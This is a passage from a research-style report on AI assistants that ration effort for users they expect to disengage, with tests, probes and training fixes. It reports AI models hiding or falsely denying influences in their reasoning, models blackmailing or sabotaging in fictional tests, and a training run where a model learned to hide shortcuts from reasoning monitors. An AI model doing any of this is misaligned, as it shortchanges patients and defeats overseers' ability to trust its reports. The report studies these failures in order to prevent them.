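Ties are a particular problem with strong models. SWAP failed on six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, because their answers were about equally good at low and high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the same result at both levels in 29 of 30 pairs. Claude Fable 5.2 showed a difference on one very hard type of problem, but an audit would have cost more than $10. In their pilots, Zhong and colleagues also found that identity made no measurable difference on some tasks, mostly those with fairly objective answers that Claude already handled almost perfectly.

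A tester can check whether a task's scores depend on effort by explicitly setting the assistant to low effort for some runs and high effort for others. If the scores do not differ, the task cannot reveal rationing. Tasks that require looking something up are more promising than puzzles, because a model, however capable, has to open a patient's medication list to detect that the patient takes warfarin.

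Opposite effects can also cancel out. An assistant might do less for silent patients on routine questions and more on dangerous ones, so the total would look fair. The tester should decide in advance which kinds of task to analyse separately.

If the clinic wants positive evidence of equal treatment, it can reverse the burden of proof, as SWAP does for relays. It first chooses the largest difference it would tolerate, say a win rate of 60% for the expected stayer, and takes as its null hypothesis that the true rate is at least that high. Each win for the stayer multiplies the evidence by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each loss by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. After 75 wins and 75 losses, the evidence is about 21, enough to reject a win rate of 60% or more. The result applies only to the tasks and signs that the clinic tested. It does not show whether extra effort would help these patients, which a random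 holdout could test.

### Whether a belief about the user is the cause

If the test finds that the assistant checks less for silent patients, it may be because the assistant expects them to leave. The assistant may also have learned to follow a record full of unanswered messages with a short reply, without predicting whether the patient will leave. The patient is worse off either way, but only the first is effort rationing, and the remedies may differ.

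Researchers can look for a forecast of disengagement in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. In 2024, researchers trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, and the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The model seemed to be keeping a profile of its user.

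Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared those probes with a classifier that used no activations, only counts of short character and word sequences in the conversation. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, and every published probe accuracy fell within the classifier's margin of error. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal the user's attributes, so the words alone were enough to identify them. Garg concludes that the results neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these attributes.

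The comparison suggests a better way to report a probe's accuracy. Garg calls what simple features of the text can predict the floor, and what the full input could predict the ceiling. The useful figure is

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the text alone gives a floor of 94%, the ceiling is 100% and the probe scores 95%, then the probe recovers only a sixth of the gap between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 50%, the same score would recover nine-tenths of the gap.

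Anyone who probes a model for whether it expects a user to return should therefore make that hard to predict from the words alone. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) shows how to do this in a study of whether a small Qwen model represents what a user means by a message. The researchers wrote the messages in eight pairs of phrasings, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that saw only the words did no better than chance (0.48), while the probe did well above chance. A tester could likewise signal likely departure in eight ways, such as unanswered reminders, a cancelled appointment or a half-finished form, then train the probe on seven and test it on the eighth.

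No published study appears to have probed an assistant for whether it expects a user to return or to follow its advice. Two studies come close. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, showed models 735 real conversations turn by turn and asked when the user would stop. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the exact turn in 10.7% of cases, below the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among the eight turns in each conversation. But the study measured how well models can play the part of a user, not what an assistant expects while it is working, and an assistant that forecasts badly can still ration effort by giving less to the wrong people.

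The other paper, *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026), has models write the user's next message after an answer to test whether they encode anything about what follows their own reply. A tester could adapt this by generating many next messages for the responsive and the silent patient, then counting how many show the patient acting on the advice.

Even a good probe would show only that the information is present, not that it affects the assistant's work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits the prompt, in *Would This Change Your Answer?* In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. An AI agent predicted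 the outcomes of such edits with or without one of three activation-reading tools, and none of the tools made its predictions more accurate. The tools often detected both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Someone with access to the model can make the edit and observe the result directly.

### Changing the belief directly

A more direct test would leave the conversation unchanged and alter only what the model infers about the user. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They define a "belief" as the answer a model gives to a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high.

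The method uses two copies of the same model, both left unchanged during training. The first copy reads a conversation, while the second sees only a question about the user. One trained component compresses the first copy's activations into 128 numbers, and another adds those numbers to the second copy's activations. Training adjusts both components until the second copy answers as the model would if it had read the conversation. The 128 numbers then represent what the model infers about the user. To edit a belief, the researchers add the average difference between two groups, for example users the model considers low-income and users it considers high-income.

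In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78% of the answers to the value the researchers wanted. The older method, which applies the same kind of edit to the raw activations, flipped 21%, and random edits of the same size flipped 13%. The advantage over the older method was smaller in the other two models: 23 and 13 percentage points.

Editing a model's beliefs about the user can also change how it treats a request. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When researchers edited its beliefs so that the user's intentions seemed benign, it refused 62% of the same requests. Editing its belief about the user's gender had about as little effect as a random edit. This is good evidence that a belief about the user can cause different treatment, though the experiment measured refusal rather than reduced effort.

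Holmov and colleagues used 13 attributes, including education, trust in AI, tolerance for errors and emotional state. None concerns whether the user will return or follow advice. A researcher could add one that does, raise and lower it while keeping the patient's question and record the same, and count how often the assistant opens the medication list.

The edits are not very precise, however. Changing one belief in Llama-3.1-8B also changed an average of 37% of the answers about other attributes. And four of the attributes (benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance for errors and a friendly style) lay in almost the same direction in the model's activations. If "likely to return" lies in that direction too, making a patient seem likely to leave would also make him seem hostile, and the assistant might do less because it distrusts him. The researcher would have to separately edit the belief about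 how hostile or friendly the patient is, and check whether effort falls just as much.

A probe's accuracy also depends on its training data. Holmov and colleagues trained one set of probes on prompts that stated the user's attributes. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on attributes the models inferred from natural conversations. A probe trained on sentences like "I won't be coming back" could therefore miss a model's prediction of disengagement based on weeks of silence.

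All of this requires access to a model's activations, which a clinic that rents a closed model doesn't have. The clinic can still change the log and compare the results. The three models in the study are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

### Why the stated reasoning may not reveal the influence

Searching the assistant's reasoning for a remark such as "he never replies, so a quick answer will do" would be much easier. Such a remark would be a strong lead, but its absence means little, because models can leave out or deny an influence on their answers. Betley and colleagues measured how often this happens. They call an influence covert if someone who took the model's statements at face value would think the answer was unbiased.

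The difficulty is that nobody can tell whether a particular answer would have been different without the influence. The researchers therefore estimate the share of affected runs from the overall rates:

share affected = (rate with the influence − rate without it) / (1 − rate without it)

Suppose the clinic's assistant skips the medication list in 20% of runs for the responsive patient and 60% of runs for the silent one. Assuming that runs unaffected by the forecast follow the responsive patient's rate, the share of the silent patient's runs affected is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 50%. In 100 runs for the silent patient, the forecast would account for 50 of the 60 skipped lists.

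A language model then sorts the reasoning in each run by what it discloses. The researchers assign the affected runs to the most open category first, then to the next, until they have accounted for all of them. With invented numbers for the clinic, this gives:

| What the reasoning says about the silence | Runs that skipped the list | Counted as affected |
|---|---|---|
| Admits doing less because of it | 5 | 5 |
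| Mentions it without saying whether it matters | 10 | 10 |
| Does not mention it | 30 | 30 |
| Denies that it makes a difference | 15 | 5 |

Even on this generous count, the assistant kept the influence hidden in 35 of the 50 affected runs, and in five of them it falsely denied it. The true number could be higher, because the assistant might have skipped the list anyway in some of the runs where it admitted or mentioned the silence.

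In the giraffe experiment, the estimated share of affected answers was about 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 16% for GPT-5.6. Gemini often admitted that it was aiming for the good cause, while the Claude models often claimed to be giving an honest, unbiased estimate. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and worked down to 36 million while insisting that it was ignoring the bet.

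Many customers see only summaries of a model's reasoning, and these can make the model look more open than it is. Betley and colleagues also examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, which almost never mentioned the bet's influence. The summaries sometimes attributed an effect to the bet when the full reasoning did not.

The influence in these experiments came from the models' own values, as it did when models retried a payment more often for recipients they liked. No one has tested whether models would be as unlikely to mention a forecast that someone will leave. Work on user identity suggests that they could be. Zhong and colleagues found that older models such as GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of their reasoning texts, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still varied with the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at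 63%. Claude Sonnet 5 differed in how confidently it predicted its own behaviour for famous AI researchers and for ordinary users, and most of that difference remained when the team turned off its reasoning, so at least some of the influence does not depend on anything the model writes before it answers.

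## Training and running a system so that effort does not depend on the prediction

Suppose paired tests show that the clinic's assistant opens the medication list less often for patients who rarely reply. The clinic would need only an afternoon to change what the assistant reads. Retraining the model would take longer and require access to it. Nobody seems to have published a trial of any remedy for effort rationing, so the results in this section come from work on related faults, such as biased medical advice and misconduct by AI agents in fictional tests.

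### Changing what the assistant reads

The simplest remedy is to keep the forecast out of the prompt. The assistant needs the patient's medication list to answer a question about ibuprofen, but not the record of how many reminders he answered. The clinic can therefore run two sessions, one that answers medical questions without the reply log and one that reads the log and plans the messages. The first session can still pick up signs of disengagement in the conversation itself, such as a curt tone, and the second may still plan fewer messages for patients it expects to disengage.

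When the assistant has to read a record that blames or doubts the patient, the clinic can raise the assistant's reasoning setting or have it clean up the record first. Huang and colleagues tried both on medical notes of this kind, using the model that had shown the most bias for each condition. Raising the reasoning setting to high or maximum reduced the bias. But the models still recommended less care as the number of stigmatising phrases grew, and extra reasoning helped much less with the most heavily stigmatised notes. For Gemini and the cirrhosis patient, it barely helped with those notes.

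For the other remedy, each model received definitions of the three types of stigmatising language, rewrote the note in neutral words while keeping all the clinical facts, and made its decision from its own version. This worked less well than extra reasoning. The researchers conclude that models struggle to recognise such language even while it influences them. Part of the remaining bias may also come from unflattering facts in some of the stigmatised notes, which a faithful rewrite would keep. A second model might do the rewriting better, but Huang and colleagues considered that impractical in most hospitals and did not test it.

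Betley and colleagues found more encouraging results for extra reasoning in a task where models had to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. At lower effort levels, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 often skipped reasoning and favoured the activities they preferred. At the maximum level, they reasoned every time and showed no bias. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed bias in this task, so extra reasoning may not work for every model.

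If reasoning does correct such biases, letting the assistant choose its own effort is risky, because an assistant that thinks less about silent patients is also less likely to notice that it is neglecting them. The clinic can instead set the effort level for each type of task, but it then also pays for high effort on easy questions.

### Changing what training rewards

A developer who trains an assistant to retain users can remove retention from the reward. This removes the incentive to neglect people who will leave anyway, but it also removes any incentive to work harder for people who could still be persuaded to stay.

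The assistant still earns nothing once a user has gone, which leaves a less obvious incentive to put less effort into users who seem likely to leave. In the earlier example, reading a user's history carefully lost the assistant 1 point at once but later earned it 2.7 points with a loyal user and only 0.3 with a wavering one. The developer can remove this difference by having a grader award the full 2.7 points on the turn when the assistant reads the history, so that careful reading gains a net 1.7 points with both users. However, the grader has to distinguish careful reading from opening a file for show, and it will sometimes reward work that nobody uses.

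The grader itself must not favour particular users. Harry and colleagues propose a rule for this, which they call state-invariance. For every answer r to a question q, a reward model RM should give the same score whether user a or user b asked:

RM(r | q, a) = RM(r | q, b)

All three reward models they tested broke this rule. They also want assistants to adapt their answers to the user's state of mind, for example by reassuring an anxious person. They compare the assistant to a good teacher, who adapts to struggling students but should not be marked down for having them.

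Taken literally, the two aims conflict. If each answer scores the same whoever asked, the best-scoring answer is the same for everyone, and training gives the assistant no reason to adapt. Assistants already adapt poorly. The three language models in the study changed their answers when the prompt contained any psychological profile, but the answers hardly differed between profiles.

A developer can avoid the conflict by splitting the score into two parts:

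score = W(r, q) + T(r, q, a)

W covers the work, such as whether the assistant opened the medication list and got the dose right, and does not depend on who asked. T covers tone, length and wording, and may depend on the person. Any fact that changes the right answer, such as a patient having stopped his warfarin, belongs in q. The split fails if T is weighted too heavily, because a pleasant answer that the assistant didn't check could then score higher than one it did.

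### Penalising the gap between matched conversations

The matched conversations from a paired test can also serve as training data. The developer gives the assistant both versions of a task and penalises any difference in the quality of its work. Write R for the usual reward, Q₁ for the average quality of the work for the responsive patient, Q₂ for the silent patient's, and λ for the weight of the penalty. Training then minimises

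loss = −R + λ·(Q₁ − Q₂)²

The penalty is zero whenever both patients get work of equal quality, even if that work is bad. Suppose the assistant can work carefully, with a quality of 9, or quickly, with a quality of 6. After a deduction for tokens, careful work scores 1 point more than quick work with the responsive patient and 2 points less with the silent one. Without the penalty, the assistant scores highest by working carefully for the responsive patient and quickly for the silent one. If λ is 0.2, the penalty for that gap of 3 is 1.8 points, and the assistant's best option is to work quickly for both, which ends the unequal treatment by making the responsive patient worse off.

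To prevent this, the developer needs a minimum standard. For each patient, the loss also includes

μ·max(0, m − Q)²

where m is the minimum quality and μ is the weight of this second penalty. With m = 8 and μ = 0.5, quick work falls 2 short of the minimum and costs 2 points per patient.

| How the assistant works | Reward without penalties | With the gap penalty | With the gap penalty and the minimum |
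|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully for the responsive patient only | 1 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Quickly for both | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Carefully for both | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Careful work for both patients is the best option only in the last column. In this example, a heavier penalty for missing the minimum would achieve the same result by itself, because the assistant can work in only two ways. A real assistant could do exactly the minimum for the silent patient and more for the responsive one, and only the gap penalty discourages that.

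### Why a single answer cannot reveal the gap

Q₁ and Q₂ are averages over many answers, but reinforcement learning often scores answers one at a time. Betley and colleagues expect this to make hidden bias hard to train away, because bias is a property of the distribution of a model's answers and can't be detected from a single answer. If the assistant skips the medication list in 20% of runs with the responsive patient and 60% of runs with the silent one, a single skipped list could have come from a run with either patient.

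Comparing one answer from each version doesn't solve the problem. If a skipped list counts as 1 and an opened one as 0, the squared difference between two answers is on average

(0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.2·0.8 + 0.6·0.4 = 0.16 + 0.40 = 0.56

Only 0.16 of this penalty comes from unequal treatment, and the rest comes from chance. An assistant that skipped the list half the time for both patients would treat them equally and still get a penalty of 0.5. It could reduce the penalty to zero by always opening the list or never opening it.

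With 16 answers to each version, the part due to chance falls from 0.40 to 0.025, but training requires 16 times as many answers. A method that needs fewer answers is to take two independent pairs and multiply the difference in one by the difference in the other. The result varies a lot from case to case, but it averages exactly 0.16.

When a program can check the work, the developer can reward the assistant directly for opening the list, whoever the patient is. Betley and colleagues similarly suggest training models to answer accurately however the question is framed, but they don't know whether the effect would carry over to questions without a checkable answer. In the clinic, those questions include how much thought to put into a reminder.

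### Consistency training

A group of methods called consistency training also aims at equal treatment, but without scoring quality. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general formula:

loss = average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

Here x is the prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two variations of it, f is the model's output or some of its internal activity, and d measures how much the two results differ. The formula does not measure quality, so a model that is equally careless with both versions satisfies it perfectly.

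Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used two methods to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore irrelevant cues in prompts, such as leading questions. One trains the model to respond as it would without the cue. The other trains the model's activations to match those it would have without the cue. Both made the model less susceptible to the cues. The training data are the model's own responses, so it isn't taught outdated answers written for an earlier model.

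A developer could use the assistant's answer to the responsive patient as the training target for its answer to the silent one. This is less likely to make the responsive patient's answer worse, because only the silent patient's answer changes, but that answer can become no better than the responsive patient's. The target has to include the searches and checks as well as the final text. Otherwise the assistant could learn to write as if it had opened the medication list when it hadn't.

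*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds methods that match other parts of a model's internal activity. It also applies consistency training to adversarial frustration over several conversation turns, which is closer to disengagement than a leading question.

Such training can remove more than the developer intended. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four methods to train two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four reduced the hints' influence, but correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The hints came before the answer options in training, and the effect was usually much smaller when they came after.

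The clinic could run into both problems. An assistant trained to disregard the reply log might also disregard an entry recording that the patient has stopped his warfarin, which should change its advice. And if the log always came first in training, the assistant might still reduce its effort because of a memory note at the end of the prompt. The developer should therefore vary where the information appears and include pairs in which the right answers differ. One of the four methods matches how often a model gives each answer over many samples. It is the most similar to the gap penalty, and in one of the two models it also depended least on the hint's position.

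### Training for the worst-served users

To write matched pairs, a developer must know which signs of disengagement affect the assistant. Hashimoto and colleagues developed a method for services that gradually lose the users they serve badly, and it requires neither this knowledge nor labels for who belongs to which group.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how badly the system did for a user. Their method, called distributionally robust optimisation, imagines that the mix of users could shift and minimises the average loss under the worst such shift:

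robust loss = highest average of ℓ over all mixes of users within distance r of the real one

The developer decides how small a group to protect. If that group makes up a share α of users, the distance is r = (1/α − 1)². Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the average loss of any group with at least that share cannot exceed the robust loss, so reducing the robust loss lowers the upper limit on every such group's average loss.

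In practice, the developer chooses a cut-off η and trains the system to minimise the average of

max(0, ℓ − η)²

Users whose loss is below the cut-off have no effect on training. For the rest, the robust measure squares the amount by which each user's loss exceeds the cut-off, so users far above it count heavily. Suppose 80 responsive patients each have a loss of 1, 20 silent patients each have a loss of 3, and the cut-off is 0.5. The silent patients account for 43% of the ordinary loss but 86% of the robust measure.

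A possible change to the assistant would lower the silent patients' loss to 2 and raise everyone else's to 1.3. The average loss would rise from 1.40 to 1.44, so ordinary training would not make the change. The robust measure would fall from 1.45 to 0.96, so robust training would make it, and the 80 responsive patients would get slightly worse service. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the losses stand for. It may be acceptable to give 80 people a blander reminder if doing so prevents a missed drug interaction for one person.

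In the researchers' simulation with two clusters of users, robust training kept accuracy at about 80%, while with ordinary training it collapsed for one cluster. In their autocomplete study, robust training raised median satisfaction in the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, but satisfaction and retention fell slightly in the other group. Participants' comments suggest that they cared more about correct guesses of slang than of common words, so the training loss did not fully match what they wanted.

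Robust training helps only if the loss is higher when service is poor. A patient who gets a thin answer may not complain, so a loss based on feedback may be low for him, and training would then not correct the poor service. The loss has to be based on checking the assistant's answers. Even then, a high loss may be due to a hard case rather than neglect. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an attacker could create bad results that look like a minority group's. They consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, where the people it protects may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

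### Teaching the reasons for equal care

An assistant trained on thousands of matched pairs may learn to pass paired tests and little else. Anthropic had this problem when it tried to correct more serious misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4, which, in fictional tests, sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations much like the tests, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this data.

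Training on conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than models trained on test-like examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

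The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to better fit its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Similar training data for effort rationing might include a conversation in which a clinic manager asks whether the assistant can stop checking doses for patients who never reply. The assistant would explain that a wrong dose can badly harm even a patient who follows advice only occasionally, and that the patient will assume someone checked it. In another conversation, an engineer might ask whether to skim code reviews that nobody reads.

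This may not work as well as it did for blackmail. An agent has to plan blackmail, so it has a chance to apply what it learned about ethics, but an assistant may skip a search without deliberating. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards that encourage exploitation. The improvements did survive further training, but that training aimed to make the model less harmful. A developer who teaches equal care but keeps rewarding the assistant for saving tokens on people who leave can't expect the effect to last.

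### Why not to penalise the written reasoning

Penalising an assistant for reasoning that shows it is doing less for a patient who never replies may hide the fault without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

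A monitor that relied on such remarks could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start of the run and at most 64% at the end. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The effect may be weaker in other models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make it easier for Gemini models to leave things out.

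Avoiding training on the reasoning doesn't guarantee openness either. Anthropic accidentally trained on the reasoning text in 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7, but in fewer than 0.01% for Opus 4.6. Betley and colleagues still found that Opus 4.6 was not consistently more open about its biases. They suggest studying a method that rewards reasoning if it helps a reader predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. This encourages disclosure, but it still trains on the reasoning, so a developer would need to check that the disclosures are true.

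It is safer to penalise the skipped check itself, which is visible in the log of tool calls, and to hide the reasoning from the person or system that scores the answer. The developer can then still read the reasoning to find out why the assistant skipped the check.

### Rules for running the assistant

A clinic that rents a closed model can't retrain it in most of these ways, but it controls the software around the model. It can start by setting a minimum level of follow-up for everyone, such as a weekly message with a question the patient can answer and an alert to a nurse after a month of silence. If a message costs one cent, weekly messages to 100 silent patients cost $52 a year. The nurse's time is scarcer, so the clinic may have to prioritize the patients a call would help most. Ordinary software should enforce the minimum, because an assistant with control over it could skip patients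 it judged not worth the effort.

The same approach works for dose questions. The software can hold back a reply until the log records that the assistant has opened the medication list. The assistant could still open the list and ignore it. A pharmacist can check for this by reviewing a random sample of answers, half of them to patients who rarely reply.

The clinic should also make the assistant's effort visible to staff and patients. For staff, it can log the effort level of every reply and the reason for any change. For patients, it can add a line such as "Checked against your medication list today" or "Not checked against your medication list". The software has to write this line from the log, because a model that skipped the check might still report having done it. Likewise, the system that runs a code reviewer's tests can generate a list of them to attach to the review. These records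 show which checks were run, but not how carefully the assistant considered the results.

Patients also need a simple way to ask for more, such as replying "more" to any message. The software should grant the request without checking the forecast again, since the same forecast could lead it to refuse. People who have stopped reading are unlikely to ask, so a lack of requests is not evidence that the minimum is high enough.

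The clinic should repeat the paired tests after every change to the model, the prompt or the format of the assistant's notes. If an outside company hosts the model, the clinic should also test on a fixed schedule to catch unannounced changes. If the assistant treats everyone equally and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clinic that tests monthly has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can reduce this to at most 5% by raising the threshold for evidence in each test from 20 to 240, but detecting a 60% win rate for the responsive patient would then take about 270 untied pairs instead of 149. To use fewer pairs, the clinic can keep the threshold at 20 and, after an alarm, repeat the test with new pairs before changing anything.

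Some of those pairs should stay hidden from whoever adjusts the prompt or trains the model. If a team keeps adjusting an assistant until it passes a familiar set of questions about warfarin, the assistant may become careful only about warfarin.
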